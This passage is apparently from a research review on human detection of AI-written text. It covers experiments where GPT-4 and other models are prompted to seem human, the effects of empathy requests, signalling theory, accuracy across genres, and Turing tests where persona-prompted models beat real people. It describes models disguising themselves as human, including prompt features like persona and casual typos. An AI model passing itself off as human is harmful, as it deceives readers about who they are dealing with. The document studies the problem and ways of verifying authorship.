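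What a cue indicates can change with the model or the kind of writing, and readers don't automatically adjust their beliefs. Czech readers in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* started with wrong assumptions about how readable and stylistically rigid GPT-4o's texts would be. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, found little evidence that people could identify the source of advice on diabetes and back pain. Readers again explained their judgments with unreliable signs, especially for diabetes.

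### Asking for empathy made the advice seem less human

Kleinberg and colleagues chose relationship advice partly because they expected empathy to help people show that they were human. Study 4 tested whether empathy also explains how a model comes to seem human. GPT-4o wrote 672 pieces of advice, half with the plain instruction and half with the seem-human instruction. Half of the prompts in each group also asked for empathy and described three elements of it: understanding how the other person feels, sharing the feeling, and showing care and a wish to help.

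One group of 219 readers rated how human the texts seemed. Another group of 232 rated whether the author seemed to notice how the friend felt, to have similar emotions or experiences, and to want to help.

The request for empathy made readers find the advice more empathic. The effect was large for understanding (d = 0.90), moderate for shared feeling (d = 0.64) and small for motivation to help (d = 0.29). But the average humanness rating was lower with the request (2.62) than without it (3.02). The instruction to seem human raised the humanness rating from 2.60 to 3.04 but had no overall effect on perceived empathy.

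The two effects on humanness added together, so advice written with both instructions should have scored about 2.8, the same as the estimate for advice written with neither. If a user asked a model to seem both caring and human, one request would cancel most of the humanness gained from the other.

Festor and colleagues found a similar separation when they compared 50 GPT-4 texts with 50 human texts. Readers rated the GPT-4 texts as less human, but new readers gave them higher scores for understanding (4.08 against 3.56) and motivation to help (4.23 against 3.92). Scores for shared feeling did not differ reliably.

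One result from Study 5 seems to contradict this. People's advice averaged 91.4 for empathy and the models' advice averaged 88.6 when scored with a dictionary that assigns empathy scores to 9,356 terms. But this method scores words one at a time, so it cannot detect when a sentence accurately restates someone's problem. Readers' ratings are better evidence of how empathic the advice seems.

### Stochastic empathy or a familiar template

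Kleinberg and colleagues call their finding "stochastic empathy", after "stochastic parrot", a well-known description of language models as systems that reproduce statistical patterns of language without understanding them. On this account, the model has learned the surface signs of empathy but has no access to what empathic words do between people. It can therefore produce either empathy or humanness without the other.

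The experiments support the separation of empathy from humanness, but they can't support the claim about understanding, because they measured ratings and word counts, and a person who understands empathy can also write something that sounds both caring and artificial. Study 4 had no human writers, so it doesn't show that the separation is unique to models. The account also doesn't explain the most surprising result. If a model imitates the way empathic people write, it isn't clear why readers should find its text less human.

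A simpler explanation is that readers have come to recognise the way chatbots express empathy. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) divided replies to people seeking support on Reddit into ten tactics, such as validating feelings, giving advice and describing a similar experience. Most of the models' replies followed one template. They first restated the person's situation and said the feelings were understandable, then gave advice and information, with more reassurance in between.

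In their first study, the template matched 83 to 90% of replies by three models and 40% of replies by paid writers with a background in psychology. In a second set of replies, which the researchers had not used to develop the template, it matched 69% of GPT-4o's replies and only 6% of highly rated comments by Reddit users. The two groups of people differ so much that some human writers, perhaps those trained to give support, could easily look like a chatbot. The clearest contrast was in how often replies described personal experience. None of the models' replies in the first study did, compared with 17% of the paid writers' replies and 68% of the Reddit comments in the second set.

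The empathy request in Study 4 is close to a request for this template, since a writer who has to show understanding will probably restate the problem and validate the feelings. The request also had its largest effect on perceived understanding. When the prompt also contained the seem-human instruction, the empathy request raised perceived shared feeling much less than it did with the plain instruction (d = 0.38 against 0.90) and hardly affected perceived motivation to help (0.07 against 0.53), but humanness ratings fell by about as much as with the plain instruction. The loss therefore doesn't seem to depend on how much shared feeling or care readers perceived, and the wording that conveys understanding is a more plausible cause.

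This explanation lacks evidence that readers recognise the template as AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to notice it after several interactions, but they did not test this. Study 5 left out the texts written with the empathy request, so it can't show whether those texts followed the template. The request may also have made the advice more formal, which could lower the ratings even if the texts didn't follow the template.

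Both accounts could be true, since a template is a statistical pattern that a model has learned. But the template explanation requires no claim about what the model understands, and it is easier to test. Researchers could give people the same three-part request for empathy and ask readers to rate the resulting advice. If that advice also seemed less human, the cause would be the wording rather than something missing in the model.

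## Why people gain little from trying to seem human

When told to seem human, GPT-4 changed its greetings, vocabulary and tone. People given the same instruction wrote almost as they had before. They may already have been trying as hard as they could, or the instruction may have confused them. Ordinary human writing may also be close to the most human a text can seem, or people may not know what readers look for. The evidence for confusion is the weakest. The evidence fits the last explanation fairly well, although nobody has tested it directly.

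### Effort and confusion

Writers in Study 1 by Kleinberg and colleagues reported high motivation with either instruction, so the instruction to seem human had little room to make people try harder and doesn't seem to have done so. But the writers given the plain instruction were motivated to give good advice and had no reason to think about seeming human. High motivation explains the result only if trying to give good advice already gives the advice most of the qualities that make it seem human.

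Confusion doesn't seem to explain the small gain, though "seem human" is an odd thing to ask of a human. Writers rated the task's difficulty at 3.50 out of 7 when told to seem human and 3.45 when given the plain instruction. The researchers calculated that these answers were about ten times as likely if the two tasks were equally difficult as if they differed. The instruction in Study 3, to avoid AI style, removed the apparent paradox, but people's ratings still didn't rise.

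Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that they have ruled out confusion as an explanation. They do seem to have ruled out confusion about the wording, but a writer can also find the task easy because they do nothing special about it. Someone who thinks "I'm human, so whatever I write will sound human" would report no difficulty and change nothing. The instruction to avoid AI style would not help this person much either, because it didn't describe how a language model writes.

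### What writers did

The 360 writers in Study 3 also described their strategies, and a program sorted the answers by topic. Of the answers, 60% were about perspective-taking, or imagining the friend's situation, 14% were about making the advice personal, and 12% were about drawing on the writer's own experience. Another 11% mentioned the cheating, which is more a detail of the scenario than a strategy. The mix of strategies did not differ reliably between the three instructions (p = 0.149). A test of this size could miss a modest shift but would probably detect a large one.

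Perspective-taking may be a poor way for writers to distinguish themselves from a chatbot, even though it is a sensible way to advise a friend. When someone asks for support, chatbots by default restate the person's situation and validate their feelings. Describing one's own experience should be more distinctive, because the chatbot replies that Gueorguieva and colleagues examined almost never did this. But only about one writer in eight named it as their strategy.

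People's wording changed a little when they were told to seem human. They used "know", "can", "right" and "just" more often, focused slightly more on the present and used somewhat fewer long words. The models' writing changed in the same ways, but much more. For word rarity, the effect of the instruction was d = 0.13 for people and 1.14 for the models. People may therefore have had a rough idea of how to seem human, but they were already writing informally and had less to change.

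### Is there a limit?

People gained less than GPT-4 from trying to seem human largely because they started with higher ratings. Even when told to seem human, GPT-4 had a lower average rating than people who weren't trying. The model could gain by dropping habits that made it look like a machine, such as writing "Dear friend". People had few such habits to drop, so to gain as much they would have had to seem more human than people normally do.

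It is unclear whether people could have scored much higher. Their average was far below the top of the five-point scale, but Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the practical maximum may be lower than 5. Readers who know that some of the texts are machine-written will doubt some of the human ones, however good they are.

Two results from earlier experiments suggest that a text can seem more human than the typical human text. The most convincing human texts in Festor and colleagues' selection had ratings close to the maximum, although luck with readers explains part of that. The machine-written profiles that Jakesch and colleagues selected to match readers' beliefs passed as human more often than people's own profiles did, so it is possible at least in profiles. Any limit is probably on how human people can make their writing seem when asked to, with no guidance and one attempt.

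Kleinberg and colleagues propose a direct test: give one group of writers detailed instructions about what makes text seem human to readers, and give another group no such instructions. If the instructed writers still gained nothing, it would be much more plausible that there is a limit to how human people can make their writing seem. If they did gain, the earlier writers probably didn't know what seems human to readers.

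### Guessing what will convince a reader

In *A Minimal Turing Test*, McCoy and Ullman (2018) asked participants to imagine that they and a smart robot were in front of a judge who would let only the one that seemed human live. Each had to offer one word from an English dictionary. Of 1,089 participants, 936 passed the attention checks, and they gave 428 different words. "Love" was the most common, with 134 choices, followed by "compassion" (33), "human" (30) and "please" (25).

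The researchers grouped the words into ten clusters by meaning and took the most popular word from each. They then showed each of 2,405 other people one pair of these words and asked which had come from the human. Exclusions left 2,084 judges, about 46 for each pair. On average, 70% of the judges who saw a pair chose the same word, compared with about 56% if everyone had guessed. The judges therefore shared views about which words seemed human, which a writer could have exploited.

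Many writers misjudged which words would make them seem human. The most convincing word was "poop", which at most 25 of the 936 writers had chosen. "Love" also did well with judges, but "human" did badly despite being the third most popular choice. McCoy and Ullman suggest that judges expected a real person to avoid a word that a robot could so easily pick. Writers who chose "human" had not anticipated this.

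Across the ten words, popularity and persuasiveness had a rank correlation of only 0.18. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated in general, because with ten words a correlation would have to be about 0.5 or more to be statistically reliable. The threat of death may also have encouraged pleas such as "mercy". No machine took part, so a "convincing" word was one that matched the judges' beliefs about people and robots.

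McCoy and Ullman also describe what an ideal judge would do. The strength of a word w is

F(w) = P(a human chooses w) / P(a machine chooses w)

If one contestant offers word a, the other offers word b, and each is equally likely beforehand to be the human, the odds that the first contestant is the human are F(a)/F(b). Here F(w) is the probability that a person chooses word w divided by the probability that a machine does. A good word is therefore one that people often choose and machines rarely do. The word "human" is a poor choice because a machine is also likely to choose it. Since the judge decides, the contestant has to estimate how likely the judge thinks people and machines are to choose each word.

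Seeming human is harder in longer texts, because different readers look for different things. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, surveyed students in Vermont and collected 6,046 reasons that Wikipedia editors had given for tagging pages as AI-generated. The students took neutrality and a lack of emotion as signs of AI, while the editors cited enthusiasm and a promotional tone. Morgenstern and colleagues argue that people often react to a mismatch between a text and what they expect in that setting. Three editors placed about 70% of the tags, so the Wikipedia results may partly reflect their habits. Still, a writer who adds warmth could seem more human to one reader and less human to another.

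GPT-4's advice went to the same mixed group of readers and its ratings still rose, so disagreement between readers can't be the whole explanation. Disagreement matters more for human writers, who have no obvious machine habits to remove and must guess which additions will make them seem more human. The writers in these experiments also got no feedback from readers, so they couldn't correct bad guesses.

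### Does the threat of detection help?

Tabach warned 12 writers about a detection tool but gave them no advice on how to avoid it. They spent about two minutes longer on each piece than the 9 unwarned writers and exchanged slightly more messages with the chatbot. The 251 judges preferred the warned writers' pieces in 54.13% of comparisons. Tabach calculated that choosing at random would produce a result this far from 50% about once in 4,000 experiments.

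That calculation treats every answer as independent, although the same 41 pieces appeared repeatedly. If one warned writer happens to have a lively style, dozens of judges will choose that writer's work, and the total will rise even though the warning didn't cause the increase. Adding more judges would give a more precise measure of the appeal of these 41 pieces, but no information about other writers.

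Judges chose some pieces about 30% of the time and others more than 70% of the time. By a rough estimate, with differences that large and so few writers, luck alone could easily move the warned group's share three or four percentage points away from 50%. The observed difference of 4.13 points could therefore have occurred even if the warning had no effect. If the answers were independent, the typical error would be about one point. Tabach acknowledges that the reported probability may be too small and plans an analysis that accounts for repeated judges and documents.

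Another weakness is how writers were assigned to groups. The paper's abstract describes the assignment as random, but according to the method section, odd-numbered participants received no warning and even-numbered participants did. Alternation can work well when people arrive in no particular order. But the researcher recruited friends and classmates and could have predicted who would get the warning, though there is no sign that this affected the groups. Dropout is a more practical concern. Alternation should have produced nearly equal groups, but 9 and 12 writers remained after incomplete sessions were removed. If the warning influenced who finished, the groups may have differed in other ways.

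Judges usually had to pick the human-written piece from two that a chatbot had mostly written, because both groups had relied on it so heavily. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) uses the term "double erasure" for heavily rewritten messages that readers can neither trace to their author nor easily identify as AI-assisted. Such messages retain little of the writer's own style that a warning could change. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about people who write without help, however one interprets the 54%.

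### The signalling argument

Knowing readers better might help people seem human for a while, but if a style convinces readers, someone can ask a model to use it. Signalling theory, which economists and biologists use to study when a visible sign can be trusted, explains why this is a problem. In *Signals, cues and meaning*, Donath (2011) calls a signal reliable if it is worth sending truthfully but not worth faking. Lifting a 200-pound weight is a reliable signal of strength because a weak person can't do it. A wedding ring is a less reliable signal of marriage because anyone can wear one.

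Applied to writing, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A style can prove that a writer is human only if machines find it very costly to copy.
2. Language models can copy the styles that readers recognise as human at almost no cost.
3. So style alone cannot prove to a reader that a writer is human.

McCoy and Ullman's formula implies the same thing. "Poop" persuades judges that a writer is human as long as they think machines rarely choose it. Once machines choose it as often as people do, F falls to 1 and the word no longer helps judges tell the two apart, so people who use it honestly lose its benefit too. Donath gives the example of harmless butterflies that evolve the warning colours of poisonous ones. If there are too many mimics, birds stop avoiding the colours, and the poisonous butterflies also lose their protection.

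In one job market, a signal of ability and effort, rather than of humanness, weakened in a similar way. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models were widely used, tailoring a proposal to the job by one standard deviation more raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Tailoring took effort, and it predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models became widely used, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and it no longer predicted successful completion.

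*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between tailoring a cover letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52% after the same site introduced a tool that wrote cover letters. Applicants used the tool for only 16.8% of letters, and employers could not see which ones. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, so people who wrote their own letters lost some of the benefit of tailoring them. Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores on the site, which are harder to fake.

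### How far the argument goes

The advice experiments only partly support the claim that models can copy human style with little effort. Adding one passage to the prompt made GPT-4 seem much more human, but readers could still notice differences, and differences could still be measured by counting words. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) also reports that traces of a machine author remain in ChatGPT's writing.

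Donath distinguishes signals, which are meant to communicate something, from evidence, which reveals information unintentionally. Average word rarity is evidence, because people don't usually choose it to convince anyone. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that readers made some use of it, but far less than they could have. Software can use it more fully, but it gives a person only limited help in persuading a human reader. The argument therefore holds better for styles that readers easily recognise than for every measurable feature of a text.

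A style can be useful evidence that a person wrote a text even if it doesn't prove it. How useful depends on how often machine texts actually have that style, which may be much less often than they could. If nearly everyone who uses a model accepts its default style, a casual, slightly untidy message is still more likely to come from a person.

People may also have reasons not to disguise machine text even when doing so is easy. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models a contest between mimics and the targets they try to fool. In the model, mimicry can remain rare even when the stakes are high, provided that detection is moderately accurate. The rate of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on how much the mimics want to succeed.

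A simplified example shows why. Suppose checking a text costs c, catching a disguised machine text is worth v, and a check catches such a text with probability q. Checking pays only if the share of disguised texts is above

m = c / (qv)

If the share of disguised text rises above m, readers check more and disguise becomes riskier. If it falls below m, they stop checking and disguise becomes safer. The share therefore tends to settle near m. If a check has a cost of 1, a value of 20 when it succeeds and a 50% chance of success, m is 10%. This level doesn't depend on how much a writer could gain from disguise.

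The threat of punishment discourages disguise only if checks are reasonably accurate and getting caught has consequences. Neither is certain for text. Readers could tell the disguised advice from human advice only a little better than chance, and an anonymous account that sends thousands of messages may lose nothing when someone identifies one of them. The threat is more credible for students and employees, but it also affects honest writers whom a reader or a tool wrongly accuses.

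### Evidence that is harder to copy

People can also offer evidence of being human that doesn't depend on style. The simplest kind is private knowledge, as when a friend mentions something that happened last week and the reader can check it against memory. Sounding personal is much weaker evidence, because a model can invent children, a home town and a painful breakup. The writers in Study 3 who made their advice personal were advising an invented friend, so readers couldn't check what they wrote.

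Private knowledge in a message is also limited evidence that a person wrote it, because someone can put the relevant facts into a prompt and let a model do the writing. A reader can then infer that someone who knew the facts was involved, but not who chose the words. That may be enough for a reader who worries about a stranger impersonating a friend, but it isn't enough for a teacher who wants to know whether a student wrote an essay.

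Shared history can help people recognise each other as human, but not once a machine has access to it. *Machine Impostors Can Avoid Human Detection* (Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment without language that paired 200 people online. Each person moved a shape around a screen and tried to show their partner that they were human. In half of the 48 rounds, a bot took the partner's place. After each round, participants learned whether they had correctly told if their partner was human, and both partners earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

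When the bot replayed the movements of people from another pair, participants were right 87.4% of the time. They had started near chance, but many pairs developed private habits, such as moving to a corner or tracing a shape, that the bot didn't share. When the bot replayed the partner's own earlier movements, accuracy was only 60.0%, because the replay contained the same habits.

These results show that people can learn to prove they are human when they get feedback and keep the same audience, neither of which the advice writers had. The advantage shrinks quickly when an impostor can copy past exchanges. Pairs facing the second kind of bot did better when they responded to each other's movements, because a replay can't respond. This defence should be weaker in text, since a language model can respond. Müller and colleagues expect that a bot built to react would probably be unbeatable even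 in their simple task.

Records of the writing process are another option. Tabach's software logged every exchange with the chatbot, so the warned writer who never used it could be identified. The log was better evidence than the writing style, but it covered only one chatbot. A writer could have used another in a separate window and retyped the answer. Recording drafts and edits would slow this kind of faking, but how much the record proves depends on whether the writer controls the device that makes it.

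## How the kind of writing matters

Most of the evidence on the instruction to seem human comes from advice written to a friend. Advice could be unusually easy or unusually hard to judge, so in Study 2 Kleinberg and colleagues gave some writers a different task about the same kinds of couples. The instruction made GPT-4 seem more human only when it was writing advice.

### Advice compared with description

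The researchers recruited 610 new writers and randomly assigned them to one of two tasks. About half wrote advice, as in Study 1. The others wrote a short description of the friend's relationship, using full sentences and the details provided. Within each task, some writers got the plain instruction and others got the seem-human instruction. The researchers excluded 78 people who misremembered their task, which left 532 human texts. GPT-4 wrote the same number from the same instructions. About 400 readers then rated the texts on the usual five-point scale.

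| Readers' AUC | Plain instruction | Seem-human instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Description | 0.60 | 0.65 |

With the plain instruction, accuracy depended heavily on the task. By the same conversion as before, the best accuracy on single texts is about 80% for advice and 57% for descriptions. With the seem-human instruction, it is 59% for advice and 61% for descriptions, so advice was no longer easier to judge. The paper's discussion gives the advice figure before conversion as 0.62 instead of 0.63, but this difference is small compared with the uncertainty of almost 0.1 in either direction. Because of that uncertainty, the small rise for descriptions could easily be chance, and a modest difference between the tasks could have gone unnoticed.

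Kleinberg and colleagues report overall averages and percentage changes, which let us estimate roughly how human each group of texts seemed. For descriptions, the table combines the results from both instructions, because the instruction to seem human had no reliable effect on them.

| Average humanness rating | Advice, plain | Advice, seem-human | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
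| GPT-4 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Difference | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

People's advice scored about 0.3 points higher than their descriptions. GPT-4's advice also scored 0.2 or 0.3 points higher than its descriptions when it was told to seem human. But most of the task effect comes from the advice GPT-4 wrote with the plain instruction, which scored about 0.7 points lower than its descriptions.

### Empathy or a conspicuous default style

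Kleinberg and colleagues attribute the task effect to empathy. In their view, people advising a friend can draw on real understanding and feeling, which is hard for a model to match. A description requires no empathy, so human and machine versions look much the same.

The writers' own answers only partly support this explanation. They rated the empathy their task required at 5.61 out of 7 for advice and 4.94 for descriptions, a real difference, but one that still leaves descriptions requiring considerable empathy. The ratings in the table are a bigger problem. About two thirds of the difference between the two tasks came from GPT-4's advice seeming more artificial than its descriptions. If people's empathy gave them the advantage, most of the difference should have come from improvement in their own texts.

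The seem-human instruction is also hard to fit into the account, because advising a friend takes just as much empathy with the instruction as without it. The instruction doesn't seem to have worked by making GPT-4 better at faking empathy. In Study 4, it had no overall effect on how empathic the advice seemed, and a direct request for empathy made the advice seem less human.

Another possible explanation is that a request for advice brings out a conspicuous default style, with greetings like "Dear friend". A description isn't addressed to anyone, so it needs no greeting, and a formal summary of the facts is close to what a person might write when asked for full sentences. This would explain why the instruction helped so much with advice and so little with descriptions, which had few obvious habits to remove.

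This explanation has a gap too. The word counts in Study 5 cover only advice, so they don't show whether GPT-4's descriptions lacked such habits. Its descriptions also scored lower than people's descriptions, so something in them still looked artificial despite the instruction.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying empathy and the form of the text independently:

| | Message to a friend | Text with no addressee |
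|---|---|---|
| **Much empathy needed** | Advice about a breakup | An account of how the friend must feel |
| **Little empathy needed** | Tips on choosing a laptop | A summary of how the couple met |

People and a model would write all four kinds of text with the plain instruction. If empathy matters, readers should be best at telling machine-written from human-written text in the top row. If the default letter style matters, they should do best in the left column, even when the message is about laptops.

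An easier test could reuse the texts that Kleinberg and colleagues have published. Someone could replace the greetings and stock phrases in GPT-4's plain advice, leave the rest unchanged and ask new readers to rate it. If the average rating rose most of the way from 2.2 to 3.2, empathy would explain little of the difference.

An older result fits the default-style explanation. Chein and colleagues (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, tested 203 people on text by the older model GPT-3.5-turbo. According to the overview in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, participants were right 57% of the time about news and 78% of the time about social media comments. A formal default style stands out more in a comment thread than in a news story. But comments are also more personal than news, so this comparison does not rule out empathy as an explanation.

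### Poems, stories and Reddit threads

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports 46.6% accuracy for poetry, based on 16,340 judgements by non-expert readers. In the experiments, which date from 2024, readers saw poems by well-known poets and by an early version of ChatGPT. The poets had no reason to show that they were human. Readers called the machine's poems human more often than the poets' own. Pure guessing or a general bias towards one answer would not produce a gap that large, so readers noticed a difference between the poems but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

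The largest recent test of fiction is *Bot or not*, published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University asked 905 adults to read a human-written story and one by ChatGPT and guess the origin of each. They did no better than chance. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI tended to do better, but knowledge of literature made no such difference. Marketplace's December radio item *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) covers the same research, so it is not a second finding.

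According to a Chinese newspaper report, 新京报's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), this result came from six stories, three by human authors and three that AI had generated from those. Hundreds of readers are enough to establish quite precisely how people judge these six stories, but not how they would judge other fiction, because three different authors might have been much easier or harder to imitate.

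Reddit discussions are the one case here in which the models were clearly trying to pass as human. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) took real threads from December 2023 and had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, replace every comment. The new threads had the same number of comments and pattern of replies, and roughly the same word counts. Readers saw both versions side by side and tried to pick the human one.

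Bouleimen and colleagues asked the model to reply like a typical Reddit user, with some typos, few full stops and an occasional emoji, and discouraged it from agreeing with others or reassuring them. This goes well beyond an ordinary request, though they call the prompt minimal. They never mentioned a judge, but in practice the prompt worked much like an instruction to seem human, a goal the real commenters did not have.

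The 203 readers who passed the attention checks chose correctly 61% of the time. They were right more often about GPT-4o (66%) than about Llama (56%).

Afterwards, the researchers examined how the 58 most accurate readers explained their choices. Most mentioned style, although the paper's text and table differ on whether tone or formality came up most often. About a fifth said the AI commenters conformed or agreed too much, even though the models had been prompted not to.

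| Kind of writing | Model | Readers | Who had a reason to seem human | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | Early ChatGPT | Non-experts | Not the poets | 46.6% |
| Short stories | ChatGPT | 905 adults | Not the authors | About 50% |
| Reddit threads | GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B | 203 adults | The models, not the commenters | 61% of pairs |

The Reddit figure comes from a forced choice, so it can be compared with the AUCs for relationship advice. It is close to the 0.58 estimated in Study 1 for telling disguised GPT-4 advice from advice by people given the plain instruction. But the advice ratings were averaged over several readers, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

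### Why genres are hard to compare

Results vary as widely within a single kind of writing as between kinds, so the gap in the table between poems and Reddit threads may not be due to the kind of writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent experiments on text, images and voices. In one, 17 people who read medical school applications judged 56% of personal statements correctly. In another, two people who rated applicants to a physical therapy programme identified AI-generated statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

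Accuracy on reviews varies too, though less. Ramos lists an accuracy of 53.2% for restaurant reviews. The average score on *Text editions*, Lancaster University's online test of hotel reviews, was 9.71 out of 15, or about 65%, by July 2026. People choose to take that test, so they may be more interested in the subject than most readers.

Results vary most for news. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants gave nearly the same ratings to fragments written by people and by six models (d = 0.04). The expert readers in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* were right 80 to 100% of the time about news in six languages. They worked with language models, judged texts in their native language and chose between a human and a machine version. A single expert often judged a whole dataset, so even within that study, the differences between genres partly reflect who judged the texts.

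Ramos concludes that people generally do little better than chance. For text, only 2 of 24 results were reliably above 50%. But the sample size behind this count is the number of readers, regardless of how many texts each one judged. With two readers, even 98% accuracy does not count as reliably above chance. Many of the experiments had fewer than 25 readers, so the low count is a sign of limited evidence more than of guessing.

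#### Length

A longer text should be easier to judge because it contains more evidence. Suppose that each comment in a thread gives an equally useful and independent hint, and that readers who see one comment per thread choose correctly with probability p₁. With k comments, the probability of a correct choice would be

pₖ = Φ(√k · Φ⁻¹(p₁))

In Bouleimen and colleagues' statistical model, readers who saw one comment were right about GPT-4o roughly 60% of the time. From that starting point, the formula predicts 76% with eight comments and 84% with sixteen, while the statistical model gives 75% and 66%. Readers seem to have used the extra evidence in threads of eight comments but not in threads of sixteen, perhaps because they stopped reading carefully. There were only about 100 judgements for each language model at each length, so the close match at eight is partly luck.

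Accuracy instead fell with length in *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, where people judged answers to open questions. Overall accuracy was 76%, but the odds of a correct judgement fell by 6.1% with every additional word, so ten more words would lower accuracy from 76% to about 63%. The extra words themselves may not have caused the drop, because people who write long answers may also write more formally, and readers could mistake that for AI. Bouleimen and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the same threads cut off at different points.

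#### Topic and comparison texts

A tightly defined topic leaves writers less room to differ. The descriptions in Study 2 all had to restate a few given facts. ChatGPT's stories started from human ones, so readers could not identify them by weaker plot ideas. Experiments that control content in this way test style more fairly, but they may underestimate how well people would detect machine text in everyday life, where content and length are often left to the model.

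The choice of human texts also matters. Bouleimen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which readers identified discussions by GPT-3 59% of the time, close to the 61% in their own experiment. In the earlier experiment, paid workers wrote the human comments specifically for the test, and those comments may not resemble real Reddit threads. Because both the machine text and the human text changed between the two experiments, the similar scores are weak evidence that several years of progress made no difference.

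*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) also concludes that accuracy depends heavily on experimental conditions. It contrasts five experienced readers who made one mistake on 300 non-fiction articles with Japanese survey participants who recognised only 31.5% of human texts. That figure covers only human texts, so it may be low more because participants tended to answer "AI" than because they couldn't tell the sources apart.

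### Liking a text and identifying its source

News reports on the Villanova research combined two results. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) describes AI texts as virtually indistinguishable from human ones and adds that people like them more. The finding about liking comes from a separate experiment in which participants didn't have to guess the source. Each read one story, not six as Il Foglio reports, labeled as written by either a human or ChatGPT.

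The researchers assigned the labels at random so they could separate the effect of the text from the effect of readers' beliefs about who wrote it. Readers rated the AI-generated story as better and more absorbing than the human one, but they also rated a story higher when its label named a human author. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that AI stories with a human label had the highest ratings.

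How much readers enjoy a text doesn't measure whether they can detect machine writing, because they can enjoy a story while knowing that a machine wrote it. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments with 27,000 participants, who enjoyed creative writing less when they believed that AI was involved, even when the text was identical. This is evidence about people's attitudes to AI, not about how well they recognise its writing.

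How much readers like a text affects detection when they treat quality as a cue. In the poetry experiments, readers rated the machine's poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty, which contributed to their mistakes. If readers assume that the better poem is the human one, a model can push their accuracy below 50% by writing poems they like more, even if those poems are no more similar to the work of real poets.

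Readers found the GPT-4 relationship advice that Festor and colleagues tested more satisfying than human advice, but it seemed less human to them, so the preference did not lead them to mistake it for human writing. The expert readers in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* usually identified the source correctly, yet overall they preferred human and machine texts about equally often. They strongly favoured the machine text only when they could not clearly tell which was which.

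In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They identified the source more often than chance, though less than 75% of the time. Overall, they did not favor either source in their agreement.

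## Live conversation, where both sides try to convince

Most of the readers described so far judged a finished text and could not question its writer. In a Turing test, the judge can ask questions, follow up on odd answers and change the subject. The people answering try to seem human, knowing they are competing with a machine that has usually been prompted to do the same. Questions should make detection easier, but they also let the people and the machine adapt to the judge.

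### Turing's game and its modern versions

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) introduced the idea as a game in which a man and a woman give typed answers to an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing thought that truthful answers were probably her best strategy. Insisting that she was the real woman would achieve nothing, because the man could write the same thing. Similarly, a writing style does not help a person show that they are human if a model can easily copy it.

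Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the usual modern version, the interrogator talks to two witnesses, a person and a machine, and both try to be judged human. A simpler two-party version has one witness, who may be a person or a machine.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, argue that the three-party version is harder for the machine. The interrogator can compare the machine with a real person instead of an imagined one, and a bias towards answering "human" doesn't help the machine.

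That bias makes two-party results easy to misread. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) summarises an early two-party test in which interrogators judged GPT-4, with its best prompt, to be human in 49.7% of games. They judged real people to be human in 66% of games, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, even though the 49.7% alone looks like guessing. By the conversion used for written advice, the difference corresponds to a correct choice about 62% of the time if both witnesses had been present.

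### The persona made the difference

Jones and Bergen's experiment is the largest three-party test of recent models in this report. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, cited earlier, is a preprint of the same study. The 284 participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific. Most played several games as interrogator and several as human witness. In each game, the interrogator chatted with two witnesses, one human and one machine, on a split screen for up to five minutes and then chose which was human. The published analysis covers 1,023 games.

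Under the rules, the human witnesses' goal was to convince the interrogator that they were human. Students received course credit and Prolific workers a flat $13.75, whether or not they succeeded. Both of the models' prompts contained the same rules, along with recent news and other facts that a participant would know. One prompt added little beyond an instruction to seem human. The other, the persona prompt, also described a character to play.

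| Machine witness | Prompt | Win rate, students | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Seem-human instruction only | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Seem-human instruction only | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Seem-human instruction only | 17% | 25% | 21% |

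The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human, so guessing would give 50%. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules, to check that interrogators could catch a weak imitation. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in almost three out of four games when it had a persona. Without a persona, it did not do reliably better than ELIZA in either group.

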